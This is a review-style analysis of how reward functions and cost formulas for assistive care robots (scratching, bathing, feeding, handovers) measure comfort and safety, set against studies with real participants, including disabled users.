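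The safety statement asked participants to imagine a real robot, and people may judge a real one differently. Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, had ten factory workers stand still while a large automated vehicle drove around them, once in reality and once in virtual reality. The workers' safety ratings averaged 0.7 points lower in virtual reality on a 5-point scale. In both settings they felt least safe when the vehicle passed closest. This suggests that virtual reality tests can identify clearly worse behaviour but are a poor guide to how safe people would feel around a real robot. The vehicle never touched anyone, so the study did not test whether this holds for physical contact.

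The absence of disabled participants is at least as serious. People who can lean forward or lift an arm can compensate for a robot's clumsy movements, but many of the robots' intended users can't move this way. Disabled people may also have different opinions of the robots. In *Validation of a Real-Time Manual Wheelchair Simulator through Biomechanical and Perceptual Measures* (2026), able-bodied people gave a wheelchair simulator an average of 9.0 out of 10. Wheelchair users gave it 6.3, or 6.8 on the 16 questions that both groups answered (calculated from the published scores). The largest gap was on expertise, where able-bodied people averaged 9.3 and wheelchair users 2.0. The study probably included very few wheelchair users, since all their averages are multiples of a third, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

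### Later comparisons between simulated scores and people's judgements

*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) returned to the scratching task with the same virtual-reality software. The robots succeeded nearly every time with the simulated person they had trained with. The team then trained other simulated people to make the robots fail while still moving much like the original one, and found many such failures. One author put on the headset to try to make the robots fail, and found that extending an arm could send one of them into an unstable spin. Adding the simulated failures to a robot's training made it harder to defeat without lowering its success rate with the original simulated person.

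This team, which included Assistive Gym's lead author, changed the scratching reward because, they write, the original did not fully capture unwanted behaviour such as swinging the arm and hitting the person. They increased the penalty for distance from the person and added one for contact anywhere other than the person's arms.

He and colleagues also compared rewards with human judgement. Five people watched 30 pairs of runs in which the simulated person moved about equally naturally but the robot earned clearly different rewards. They rated, from 0 to 7, how well the robot scratched and how much danger it caused. The lower-reward runs had higher danger scores, but the team calculated these scores by subtracting the scratching rating from the danger rating. A robot rated 0 for scratching and 2 for danger would therefore score as more dangerous than one rated 6 for both. The result supports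 the reward as a whole but cannot show whether its penalties reflect danger.

*R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots handing objects to people, found a sharper disagreement. It tested four methods in simulation and then had 30 people take objects from a real robot arm. A simulated handover failed the safety check if the robot touched the person's hand. Although this check was pass-or-fail rather than a weighted penalty, it also stood in for a person's judgement. The table gives the average ratings on a 5-point scale.

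| Method | Failed safety check in simulation | Comfort rating | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-Handover | 6.3% | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| FC-Handover | 6.6% | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Handover-VA | 10.2% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Contact-Handover | 3.6% | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Three of the methods rank in the same order on simulated safety and on people's ratings, but Contact-Handover had the best simulated safety and the worst ratings for both comfort and safety. On the real robot, sensor noise led it to grip objects where the person wanted to hold them, which forced awkward grasps and made some objects slip. The safety check had no term for this. The real robot also behaved differently from the simulated one, and its success rate fell from 66% to 57%, so even a perfect measure of comfort could have missed the problem if it was applied only in simulation.

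Studies with real touch have mostly measured things other than comfort. In *GenPHRI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), including Erickson, trained policies to imitate simulated demonstrations on 100 different bodies, then had a real robot wipe and scratch 12 people. The robot reached 80% of the targets in bathing and 79% in scratching, compared with 86% and 92% in simulation. When people moved their arm during scratching, the real figure fell to 63%, while the simulated one stayed at 92%. Training on varied bodies seems to help a good deal, but simulated movement still falls short of real movement. Participants rated how closely the robot followed its instructions, but the researchers did not ask them whether the contact was comfortable.

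Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, came closer to asking that. They surveyed 98 people, many with disabilities or limited mobility, about where on the body a robot's touch would be acceptable. For each body part they set a comfort limit at 70% of a published pain limit, reduced further for parts that people chose less often. If a part had a pain limit of 100 N and people chose it half as often as the favourite, its limit would be 35 N. Assistive Gym, by contrast, applies one weight to force anywhere away from the target. The survey didn't ask how hard a touch people would accept, so the limits in newtons remain partly a guess. Madan and colleagues also caution that stated preferences can differ from comfort under real contact. In their bathing test, seven of eight people preferred a robot that learned from their feedback to one that followed a fixed rule, but none of the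 eight had a visible mobility limitation.

For *RABBIT* (2024), researchers adjusted a bathing robot's force to each person's feedback and then asked whether the force had been comfortable. The 12 participants, including a 45-year-old who had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years, gave high ratings. None of these studies compared a weighted penalty score with comfort ratings from the people such robots are meant to help.

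## Assistax: preferred ranges of force and speed for each user

Assistive Gym uses the same comfort weights for every person the robot helps. Assistax, a newer simulator from the University of Edinburgh and the Honda Research Institute, gives each simulated person a preferred range of force, a preferred range of speed, and weights for how much each preference matters. Its robot earns reward for staying inside these ranges, whereas Assistive Gym's robots lose reward for every movement and for each newton of force applied in the wrong place.

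The first version of *Assistax* appeared in 2025 with three tasks (scratching, bed bathing and arm lifting), and its simulated people differed in arm strength and mobility. The 2026 journal version adds feeding and tooth brushing, and its people also differ in what they prefer. The simulator is fast enough to make a large population practical. A training run of 40 million steps takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with roughly 8.3 hours in Assistive Gym, so 630 consecutive runs would take about nine days instead of seven months. The team achieved this speed by building bodies and furniture out of rigid capsules and boxes, so the simulated skin doesn't give way when a tool presses on it.

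### How the ranges work

Let $x$ be the robot's contact force or the speed of its end effector, and let the person's preferred range run from $x_{\min}$ to $x_{\max}$. The robot's score for that quantity at each step is

$$\operatorname{Pref}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_{\min} \le x \le x_{\max}, \\ \exp\left(-\dfrac{(x-c)^2}{2h^2}\right) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the middle of the range and $h$ is half its width. Inside the range the robot gets full marks, and outside it the score falls along a bell curve. The default ranges are 1.5 to 3.5 N for force and 0.06 to 0.14 metres per second for speed.

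For the default force range, $c$ is 2.5 N and $h$ is 1 N. The scores below follow from the formula but don't appear in the paper.

| Force | 0 N | 1 N | 1.5 to 3.5 N | 3.6 N | 4 N | 5 N | 6 N | 20 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.04 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0 |

The score drops from 1 to 0.61 at the edge of the range, because the bell curve is centred on the middle of the range and has already fallen that far by the edge. Measuring the distance from the nearest edge instead would remove the jump. The curve is also symmetrical, so not touching the person at all scores the same as pressing with 5 N. Above about 6 N the score is practically zero, so pressing harder adds almost no further penalty.

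The width of the range also controls how quickly the score falls. Someone who accepts anything from 1 to 5 N still gives a score of 0.32 for no contact and 0.04 for 8 N. Someone who wants between 2 and 2.1 N gives 2.2 N a score of only 0.01. The formula can't describe a person who accepts a wide range of forces but strongly dislikes anything above it.

The speed reward has the same shape. Suppose the robot's hand starts one metre from an itch and, after it arrives, can keep earning the speed reward by scratching at the preferred speed. The table shows how much speed reward the robot loses on the way, measured in seconds of full speed reward. This calculation is not from the paper either.

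| Speed | Time to arrive | Speed reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 10 s | 0 |
| 0.2 m/s | 5 s | 4.8 |
| 0.5 m/s | 2 s | 2 |
| 1 m/s | 1 s | 1 |

Once the hand is moving well above the preferred speed range, going faster loses less reward in total, because the score can't fall below zero and the movement ends sooner. The slow approach loses no speed reward but arrives nine seconds later than the fastest one. In scratching, the maximum preference reward is no larger than the maximum task reward, so nine more seconds of scratching would easily make up for one second of lost speed reward. The preferred range therefore encourages the right speed during scratching but does little to prevent a lunge towards the person. Feeding has an extra reward for approaching at a suitable speed, but that reward is also bell-shaped.

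The third preference is for fewer separate touches. Each time the force rises from below 0.1 N to 0.1 N or more, the robot incurs a penalty with a weight of −0.03. According to *Assistax*, this should discourage poking and encourage sustained contact. However, if the force preference has a weight of 1, the robot loses 0.96 for each step without contact, about 32 times as much as for a new touch. The preferred force range therefore discourages poking far more than the touch penalty does, except for people who give force very little weight.

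### A fixed budget for preferences

Assistax scales each person's weights so that the positive parts of the preference reward can never add up to more than a fixed budget $B$ per step. For force, the reward is

$$r_{\text{force}} = B\,\frac{w_f}{w_s + w_f + w_a}\,\operatorname{Pref}(f),$$

where $w_f$, $w_s$ and $w_a$ are the weights for force, speed and action efficiency. The paper doesn't define action efficiency, which presumably rewards small motor commands. Speed gets the same treatment, and the touch penalty is scaled by the same factor.

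Suppose $B$ is 3 and all three weights are 1, so each part is worth up to 1 point per step. If the person's force weight rises to 4, force becomes worth up to 2 points and the other two only 0.5 each, so caring more about force makes the other preferences count for less. If all three weights rise tenfold, these rewards don't change. The rule is therefore the same for a person who finds every touch painful and a person who hardly minds, provided their weights have the same proportions. An overall multiplier in the formula could separate them, but the paper presents it as a global factor, not as one of a person's preferences.

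The size of the budget is less clear. Assistax sets it at 40 to 50% of the maximum reward per step, but elsewhere describes it as 40 to 50% of the overall reward. The first two columns below come from the paper, and the last two are derived from them.

| Task | Maximum task reward | Maximum with preferences | Preferences as share of total | Preferences relative to task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
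| Scratching | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 100% |
| Bed bathing | 1,156 | 2,312 | 50% | 100% |
| Arm lifting | 11,280 | 15,792 | 29% | 40% |
| Feeding | 4,700 | 6,580 | 29% | 40% |
| Tooth brushing | 3,140 | 4,396 | 29% | 40% |

Neither way of counting gives 40 to 50% for all five tasks. The team may have used 50% of the total for two tasks and 40% of the task reward for the other three. As a result, comfort counts 2.5 times as much relative to the task when a robot scratches an arm as when it puts a spoon or toothbrush in someone's mouth. Most people would probably want comfort to count more when the robot is putting something in their mouth.

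The preferences can also conflict with the task reward, which has its own force targets. The target for scratching is 3 N, which is inside the default range, but the target for feeding and tooth brushing is 1 N, which is below it. In feeding, raising the force from 1 N to 1.5 N lowers the task reward for contact from its peak of 0.37 to 0.33, but raises the preference score from 0.32 to 1. By this calculation, the robot gets more reward by pressing with 1.5 N whenever the force preference is worth more than about 0.05 points per step. The preference term, which is meant to represent comfort, would then make the robot press 50% harder on the mouth than the task requires.

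### What a bounded reward gains and loses

Because every score lies between 0 and 1, the designer knows the largest possible preference reward before training starts and can set a budget. The bounds also limit the effect of extreme values on training. Colliding rigid shapes can produce brief, very large forces in a simulator, and with Assistive Gym's penalties one such spike might outweigh much of a run. In Assistax, a spike removes at most one step's force reward.

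The bounded score also gives a clumsy robot little reason to avoid people. Staying away scores 0.04 for force, so even a violent press scores only 0.04 less. A robot trained in Assistax is therefore unlikely to become like the cup robot that never delivered.

Assistax's score is a poor guide to safety because it barely changes between 6 N and 50 N. Pressing with 50 N scores practically the same as pressing with 6 N, though 50 N might bruise a frail person and 6 N probably wouldn't. Assistive Gym's penalty near the target at least keeps growing with force. This flatness in Assistax's score also makes learning harder, since a robot that cuts its force from 30 N to 15 N gets no improvement in its score.

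The task rewards do not solve this problem. In bed bathing, the robot gets credit for a wiped spot if the sponge is close enough and touching the arm, however hard it presses. In scratching, feeding and tooth brushing, the force term shrinks as force rises above the target, but it also stops at zero. A designer could keep the comfort ranges and add either a penalty that grows above some higher force or a hard limit like the one researchers have used for robot dressing.

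### Testing robots on 625 unfamiliar people

The team created its simulated people by training a robot and a person together on each task with a shared reward, as Erickson's team had done in Assistive Gym. Each person had randomly drawn preferences and one of seven disability settings. After the team rescaled the rewards to make them comparable, adding preferences made no meaningful difference to how well these pairs performed.

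The team then discarded the robots and kept the people, 630 per task. A new robot trained with only five of them, whose policies were now fixed, and then assisted the other 625. To make this hard, the team chose the five people with the highest weights on speed. Since a higher weight on speed leaves less for force, those people probably gave the robot less reason than usual to learn about force.

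The robots did clearly worse with the unfamiliar people. The team compared the full rewards with the preference rewards alone and attributed almost all of the gap to preferences. So the robots could still do the tasks, but not in the way each new person wanted.

This can't be due to a lack of information, because at every step Assistax gives the robot seven numbers containing the person's ranges and weights. But with only five examples, a neural network can do well in training by learning five styles of movement, without learning how its behaviour should change when one of the numbers changes. The original Assistive Gym robots, trained with only two bodies, had a similar problem with real people.

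According to *Assistax*, the gap "drops significantly" if the robot trains with more people, or if the team picks the training and test people at random from the whole population. The paper gives no figure for either case, so it's unclear how many training partners a robot would need.

### Working out preferences that the robot isn't told

A robot helping a real patient isn't given the seven numbers that describe the patient's preferences. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (2024), the robot knows only the task reward, while the simulated person's reward also includes penalties for spills, off-target force and force above 10 N. The robot has to estimate the person's penalty weights from their interactions.

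The team added two parts to an ordinary robot trained with PPO in Assistive Gym. The first predicts how the person will move over the next 5 to 10 steps, and the robot uses that prediction when it chooses an action. The second estimates the weights in a repeating cycle:

1. The robot and person complete a batch of runs, and the software records the spills and forces in each.
2. An algorithm draws many possible sets of weights, favouring those that would make the recent runs look good to the person.
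3. It blends the result with its earlier estimate.
4. The robot adds the estimated preference reward to its task reward and continues training.

Assistax also scales the estimated preference reward by the robot's latest success rate, so the robot learns to do the task before it learns to do it gently.

This method assumes that recent runs reveal what the person wants, but the robot also shapes those runs. If it presses lightly, the algorithm may infer that the person dislikes pressure, and if it spills a lot, the algorithm may infer that spills hardly matter. The paper argues that behaviour becomes more consistent and informative as training goes on, which is plausible when the simulated person is also learning to get what they want. However, it doesn't compare the estimated weights with the true ones, so we can't tell from the results whether the robot identified anyone's preferences.

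The team tested four sets of preferences in addition to Assistive Gym's defaults. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the force above the 10 N threshold that adds as much penalty in one step as one spilled piece of food. This calculation assumes that the penalty applies only to the force above the threshold.

| Setting | Off-target force | High force | Spill | High force equal to one spill |
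|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (default) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 20 N |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 N |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 N |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 20 N |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 10 | 2,000 N |

These people differ far more than Assistax's do. The high-force weight varies by a factor of 1,000, and the weight on force relative to spills varies by a factor of 10,000. Setting 3 represents someone with few demands, whose weights are all a tenth of the defaults. Assistax's budget rule would make this person identical to the default one, because the proportions are the same. Setting 4 is supposed to represent someone who doesn't mind force but hates spills, yet its weight for off-target force is ten times the default.

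The next table gives the team's feeding results with the Sawyer robot, averaged over the four preference settings. The person's reward combines the task reward and the penalties.

| What the robot had | Person's reward | Spill penalty | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 109.1 | 2.7 | 98.8% |
| Task reward and movement prediction | 118.2 | 2.9 | 98.8% |
| Task reward, movement prediction and estimated weights | 118.7 | 0.7 | 100% |
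| The person's own reward, without prediction | 116.0 | 0.4 | 100% |

Predicting movement accounts for 9.1 of the 9.6 points gained, and it would probably help just as much if everyone had the same preferences. Estimating the weights added only half a point overall but cut the spill penalty by about three quarters. The penalty for hard pressing also fell, but the paper's tables list the first robot's as both 4.6 and 18.6. The larger figure is about four times the smaller, so it may be a sum over the four settings instead of an average.

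The robot with estimated weights also scored higher than the one trained on the person's true reward. Only the first could predict movement, so the result doesn't show that estimated preferences work better than true ones. A fairer comparison would have given both robots the same prediction.

In single comparisons on other tasks, the full method raised success from 15% to 60% in bed bathing and from 90% to 100% in drinking. These success rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 test runs each. The paper also reports higher "user satisfaction", but all the users were simulated, and satisfaction means the reward the software calculated for them.

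The estimation would be hard to use with a real person in its present form. It happens during training, over many batches of runs, and training a feeding robot took about 12 hours of computing. A patient would have to put up with the robot's early mistakes while it gathered data.

### Whether the sampled ranges match real people

Assistax draws the lower end of each person's force range uniformly from 1 to 2 N, and the upper end from between that value and 5 N. For speed, the lower end is between 0.03 and 0.08 m/s, and the upper end is between that value and 0.20 m/s. The average ranges are about 1.5 to 3.3 N and 0.055 to 0.13 m/s, very close to the defaults. The preferences therefore vary around the designers' own guess, and *Assistax* cites no measurements of people to support it.

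Real preferences are probably also correlated. Someone with painful skin might want light pressure, slow movement and few separate touches, but independent draws would rarely produce that combination. *Assistax* also draws preferences separately from disabilities, though a person with a tremor may well have different wishes from a person with stiff joints. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research in which robots adapted to groups of similar users and became more efficient at assembly work. If care preferences also form groups, a robot might need to recognise only a few types of person, which could be easier than adapting to 625 random combinations. This would have to be checked with patients, since assembly workers have different needs.

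A single range per person is a simplification too. Assistax uses the same force range for the arm and the mouth, whereas Madan and colleagues set a separate limit for each part of the body. Some preferences have nothing to do with force or speed. *Improving through Interaction* cites evidence that people value control over how a robot helps them and can feel that a fully autonomous robot takes it away. For *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), researchers asked 10 adults with severe physical impairments about the robot's speed, how close it should stand and how often it should tell them what it was doing. Assistax has no equivalent of the last two.

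Assistax can still test whether an algorithm can adapt to new numbers, which is its main purpose. For a real robot, somebody would have to find the right numbers for each person, and people may not want to supply them directly. In another experiment by Madan and colleagues, 11 people felt a robot arm press against their arm or abdomen and gave feedback either by describing the contact or by setting its magnitude. Ten preferred describing it, and they found it significantly less mentally demanding and less irritating. All 11 were aged 21 to 28 and had no mobility limitations, but a patient who tires easily would probably be even less willing to set numbers.

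A care robot may need to turn a remark such as "a bit lighter" into a new force range. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* studies this kind of natural-language feedback with people who have paralysis, but its robot only fetched objects and placed them nearby. The researchers deliberately left out feeding and direct handovers, so their study doesn't cover preferences about touch.

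## Robot feeding: measuring comfort when food enters the mouth

Feeding is probably the care task in which comfort is hardest to measure, because the person has to push back on the robot. A hard push is a sign of trouble when a robot wipes someone's arm with a sponge, but it is normal when someone bites food off a fork. Researchers have mostly estimated comfort from how far the robot intrudes on the space around the face and how much force it puts on the mouth. Their robots plan their movements or react to a force sensor instead of learning by trial and error, but the penalties and weights raise the same questions as those in a reward function.

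### Scoring the space around the face

Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer*, built a system that plans how to bring food on a fork into the mouth. A baby carrot stuck crosswise on a fork can enter a mouth in many ways. Some bring the robot arm close to the person's eyes, and others leave most of the carrot outside. The system chooses a path in five steps:

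1. A camera records the shape of the food and its position on the fork. The software then builds a simulation in which the mouth is a rigid tube with an oval opening.
2. The software draws many possible final positions for the food at random and discards those in which the food would hit the mouth. A neural network trained on a million simulated examples speeds this step up from 5.6 seconds to 0.015.
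3. A clustering algorithm picks a few varied positions from the ones that are left.
4. A search program grows branching paths from the fork's starting position and from each final position until they meet, favouring branches with a low cost.
5. The robot follows the complete path with the lowest cost.

The comfort cost is based on personal space. Let $z$ be a point's distance from the face, measured along a line straight out of the mouth, and let $d$ be its distance from that line. In simplified form, the cost of having part of the robot, fork or food at that point is

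$$c = 1 - e^{-k\,d^2/z^2},$$

where $k$ is larger above the mouth than below it, to keep the arm out of the person's view. The cost depends only on the ratio of $d$ to $z$, so points with equal cost form a cone that widens away from the face. Taking $k = 1$ for illustration, a part of the arm 5 cm off the line costs 0.01 at half a metre from the face, 0.22 at 10 cm and 0.63 at 5 cm. The software averages this cost over a grid of points as seen from the face.

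The efficiency cost is the cube root of the share of the food that would be left after the bite. If an eighth of the carrot is left, the cost is 0.5, so getting the last eighth into the mouth lowers the cost as much as getting in the first seven eighths. This pushes the planner strongly towards finishing the food in one bite.

The total cost of a path combines the two:

$$\sum_j \ell_j\,(1 + \gamma_C\, C_j) + \beta_C\, C_{\text{end}} + \beta_E\, E_{\text{end}}.$$

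Here $\ell_j$ is the length of the path's $j$th piece, $C_j$ is the average comfort cost there, and $C_{\text{end}}$ and $E_{\text{end}}$ are the comfort and efficiency costs of the final position. The weight $\gamma_C$ sets how much extra distance the planner will accept to avoid discomfort. If $\gamma_C$ were 2, a stretch with a comfort cost of 0.5 would count as twice its real length, and the planner would accept a detour up to twice as long to avoid it.

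To choose the weights, Belkhale and colleagues ran more than 500 simulated bites at a range of settings.

| Weights | Average comfort cost | Average efficiency cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen setting | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| More weight on comfort | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| More weight on efficiency | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Path length only | 0.79 | 0.91 |

They picked the "elbow" of the trade-off, where improving either cost further makes the other much worse. Based on these averages, the comfort-heavy setting would be better only for someone who cared at least 14 times as much about a unit of comfort cost as about a unit of efficiency cost. The efficiency-heavy setting would be better for someone who cared roughly 2.5 times as much about efficiency. These ratios are not in the paper. The chosen weights therefore suit a fairly wide range of preferences, if the two formulas measure what people care about.

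### Six people and a carrot

Belkhale and colleagues tested the system on six non-disabled people aged 19 to 55. They excluded disabled participants because of Covid-19 and safety concerns. A robot arm offered each person carrots in four orientations, using four methods: a fixed final position, the comfort cost alone, the efficiency cost alone, and both costs together. It ran each combination twice. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how easily and how comfortably they could take a bite, and ranked the methods. The table lists the statistically significant differences.

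| Measure | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Ease | Both costs beat comfort only and fixed position; efficiency only beat fixed position |
| Comfort | Both costs and comfort only each beat fixed position |
| Overall rank | Both costs beat every other method; comfort only and efficiency only each beat fixed position |

Participants clearly liked the combined method best. The support for the comfort formula is weaker, because planning for comfort alone did not produce significantly higher comfort ratings than planning for efficiency alone. With six participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The statement participants rated, "I was able to comfortably take a bite", also mixed comfort with ease of taking the bite, so a carrot that stopped out of reach would score badly even if its approach was pleasant.

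The participants' behaviour and comments support the formula better. Participants tended to move back when the fork came from above and lean in when it came from below. Some said that the robot should have approached from below, or that they disliked having it close to their face.

The team considered several objective measures before choosing questionnaires. Travel time varied from 9 to 17 seconds, but mostly reflected how far the arm had to move. All the paths were smooth, so jerk would not have distinguished them. The team rejected force because each bite jolts the fork, often with noticeably more force than the small contacts that might make the transfer uncomfortable. A reward function that subtracted all force on the fork could therefore penalize a successful bite more than a scrape on the lip.

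They object to using raw force to score a whole bite, but they didn't treat force as harmless. Their robot abandoned its planned movement and gave way whenever the force on the fork exceeded about 0.25 N. They also suggest that pressure on the mouth from awkwardly placed food may have affected the comfort ratings.

### Changing the stiffness during a bite

The personal-space cost covers the approach to the mouth but not what happens inside it. Shaikewitz, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing*, argue that the right stiffness changes during a bite. With a strawberry, for example, they suggest that the fork should give way easily as it enters, hold firm while the person bites, and stay firm in the exit direction so that the person can pull the food off.

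Their controller measures the force $f$ on the fork and makes the robot yield by an amount that depends on

$$k_P\, f + k_I \int f\, dt.$$

The first term responds to the current push and the second to continued pushing. Larger constants make the fork yield more. The finished system uses two settings for the three stages. While the fork enters and waits for a bite, $k_P$ is 7 and $k_I$ is 20. Once the sensor registers a vertical force of 0.3 N, or 1.5 seconds pass without a bite, $k_P$ drops to 2 and $k_I$ to 1 for movement into and out of the mouth, but the fork still yields easily to sideways and vertical pushes. The robot stops if the force exceeds 3 N.

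Eleven able-bodied people tried this phased controller on eight foods. They compared it with two fixed-setting controllers (one stiffer, one more yielding), a fork held outside the mouth, and a human feeder. The table gives the median comfort ranking for each group of foods (1 is best, 5 is worst) and the number of successful bites out of 66.

| Method | Tofu, cheesecake | Berries, tomato, broccoli | Carrot, pineapple | Successful bites |
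|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feeder | 2 | 1 | 2 | 66 |
| Fork held outside the mouth | 2 | 3 | 4 | 65 |
| Phased controller | 3 | 3 | 4 | 62 |
| Stiffer controller | 4 | 4 | 3 | 63 |
| More yielding controller | 5 | 5 | 4 | 59 |

Among the three methods that put the fork in the mouth, the phased controller ranked best for softer foods. For carrot and pineapple, people preferred the stiffer controller, because rigid food grips the fork and is hard to pull off if the fork moves with it. The best stiffness therefore depends on the food as well as the stage of the bite.

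The controller that yielded most to pushes usually ranked last for comfort, although yielding should reduce the force on the mouth. This is evidence, though not decisive, that less force doesn't always mean more comfort. The fork also jittered under this controller, which could have caused unpleasant contacts, and Shaikewitz and colleagues do not compare the forces the methods produced.

They also used a version of the earlier personal-space cost to evaluate a new wrist joint. In simulations of 10,000 fork positions, the wrist lowered the cost, and they present this reduction as an improvement in perceived comfort. But that cost had not clearly predicted people's comfort ratings in the carrot study, so the result mainly shows that the wrist keeps the arm farther from the face.

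### The bite with the least force

In *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding*, by contrast, San, Ravichandram and colleagues (2025) defined the most comfortable bite as the one with the least contact force. They built a simulated head with soft skin over a rigid skull and a jaw that opens and closes. A simulated robot arm put a spoon into its mouth at different angles and depths. The researchers first varied how the spoon went in, then how it came out.

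At each time step, the software averaged the force over all the points where the spoon touched the head. San and colleagues compared spoon movements by the highest of these averages, which they call the peak force, and by the sum of the averages over the whole bite. The best movement went straight in, at 90 degrees to the mouth, to a depth of 70 mm, and then straight out. The spoon's bowl was 60 mm long, so the whole bowl and a little of the handle entered the mouth.

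This entry had the lowest total force, but its peak was 2.89 N, compared with 2.08 N for a 50 mm entry at 110 degrees. San and colleagues chose the lower total because they thought a person would be unlikely to notice a difference of less than 1 N. That reasoning seems inconsistent with the practice of other teams, since Belkhale's robot gave way at 0.25 N and a more recent feeding robot stops at 1 N when it approaches the face. No participant in any of these studies rated two bites that differed only by 0.8 N, so the assumption remains untested.

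Averaging over contact points can also hide a painful contact. Suppose the spoon digs into the gum with 6 N and touches the lips at two other points with 0.3 N each. The average is 2.2 N, lower than the peak for the recommended bite. Without the two light touches it would be 6 N, so adding gentle contacts makes the bite appear more comfortable. The total has a different problem, which is that San and colleagues did not scale it by the length of a time step.

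The simulated head stays still and has no tongue, so inserting a spoon to the recommended depth of 7 cm might cause little force in the simulation and still make a real person gag. San and colleagues acknowledge the missing anatomy and plan to check the simulated forces against real measurements, but have not yet tested the recommended movement on people.

### Which forces cause discomfort

The two views of force conflict less than they seem to. In San and colleagues' best simulated bite, force peaked when the mouth closed on the spoon, as Belkhale and colleagues would have expected. But the simulated jaw presumably closed much the same way every time, so differences in force between runs mostly came from the spoon's position. With real people, some of the difference would come from how hard they chose to bite.

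A penalty on peak force can be misleading if it includes the person's own bite. Suppose that in one transfer, the spoon barely touches the person on the way in, and the person bites with 4 N. In another, the spoon scrapes the gum with 1 N, and the person bites with 2 N. The penalty would be higher for the first transfer, though most people would probably prefer it. If the penalty excluded the bite, it would be higher for the second.

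A robot has to recognize a bite before it can leave it out. In *Feel the Bite*, Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024) trained software to classify each contact as an accidental bump, a bite, a spasm, or a push with the tongue to guide the fork. The software uses a tenth of a second of force and camera data. They then tested how much it helps the robot to know the kind of contact, and for this test they told the robot the true kind. Fourteen people without mobility limitations, trained by an occupational therapist, acted out the movements of someone who has spasms and can bite on only one side of the mouth.

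When the robot kept heading for its target during a spasm, it exerted significantly more force than versions that gave way, and participants rated it uncomfortable. Here force and discomfort rose together, which supports San and colleagues. But another version treated every contact as a bite and pulled the fork out at once. Participants found this version the least satisfying, even though leaving the mouth at the first touch is an effective way to avoid force. A penalty on all contact would encourage similar behaviour.

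The evidence so far suggests that force is a useful measure of comfort if the robot can identify what caused it. To test this, researchers could feed people who need help eating, record the force throughout each bite, label its cause, and ask about comfort separately from ease. They would need to vary the spoon's path while keeping the force similar, and vary the force along the same path. If peak force over the whole bite predicted comfort as well as the labelled forces did, San and colleagues' simpler measure would be good enough. If predictions improved after removing the force of the person biting down, Belkhale and colleagues' objection would hold. If comfort changed with the path even when force stayed the same, the reward function would need a personal-space penalty as well as a force penalty.

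Jenamani and colleagues' software scored 0.72 out of 1 when labelling the 14 participants' movements, and 0.77 after training on about ten examples of each kind of contact per person. A penalty based on these labels would therefore sometimes treat a bite as a collision, or a spasm as a bite.

The simulated feeding penalties in Assistive Gym would need a lower threshold regardless of what the experiment found. They apply to force near the mouth only when it exceeds 10 N, more than three times the level at which Shaikewitz and colleagues' robot shuts down.

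### What people who need help eating ask for

Several recent studies asked people with motor impairments directly what they want from a feeding robot. The studies were small, and some used no working robot, but participants expressed many wishes unrelated to force, speed or spills.

Comfort depends partly on when the robot offers each bite. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) uses a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat to detect head movement, chewing and talking. Software predicts how many seconds remain until the person wants the next bite, and the fork advances only when the prediction falls below a threshold that the person sets. Two people with motor impairments tried it at home. One, a woman with multiple sclerosis, said caregivers offer food while she is still chewing or talking: "It drives me crazy." A robot that interrupted her this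 way would incur no penalty from the usual reward terms if it moved the fork slowly, spilled nothing and never touched her.

The woman chose the most assertive setting and the man chose the least assertive. He tried no other setting, so his choice is weak evidence that he needed a different one from hers. When Jenamani and colleagues' robot fed 13 people with severe mobility limitations, one found it a little too fast and another found it too slow. A speed penalty measures the right quantity here, but no single weight would suit both of those people.

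Conversation makes timing harder. Padmanabha and colleagues also tested 15 people without impairments. Thirteen said the food came at the right time when they ate alone, but only eight said so when they ate while talking to someone. A designer could penalize the robot for advancing while a person talks, but the robot would need sensors like these to detect that the person is talking.

Many users also want control over the meal. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues developed a robot with two community researchers who have quadriplegia. One of them, who had long let only his mother feed him, said a robot appealed to him because "it would be me feeding me". He and the team noted that during a meal the person may cough, join a conversation or no longer want the bite, so they built an interface that lets the person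 pause the robot, send it back or redirect it at any time. A task reward for food reaching the mouth is the same whether or not the person still wants the food. Five other users and one of the community researchers ate meals with this robot outside the laboratory, and most users rated it above caregivers for independence and control.

People also want to know what the robot is about to do. The care recipients consulted for *FEAST* (2025), another feeding system, wanted it to adapt from meal to meal, but in ways they could understand and predict. In Rainbolt, Sathanur and colleagues' *Study in Spoons* (2026), a man with quadriplegia watched videos of a robot that sometimes swung its arm overhead between the bowl and the mouth, and said he "would have kill-switched immediately". A personal-space penalty might discourage that movement. But predictability also depends on whether the robot moves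 as it did last time, and a reward calculated from one run at a time can't account for that unless the robot keeps a record of earlier runs.

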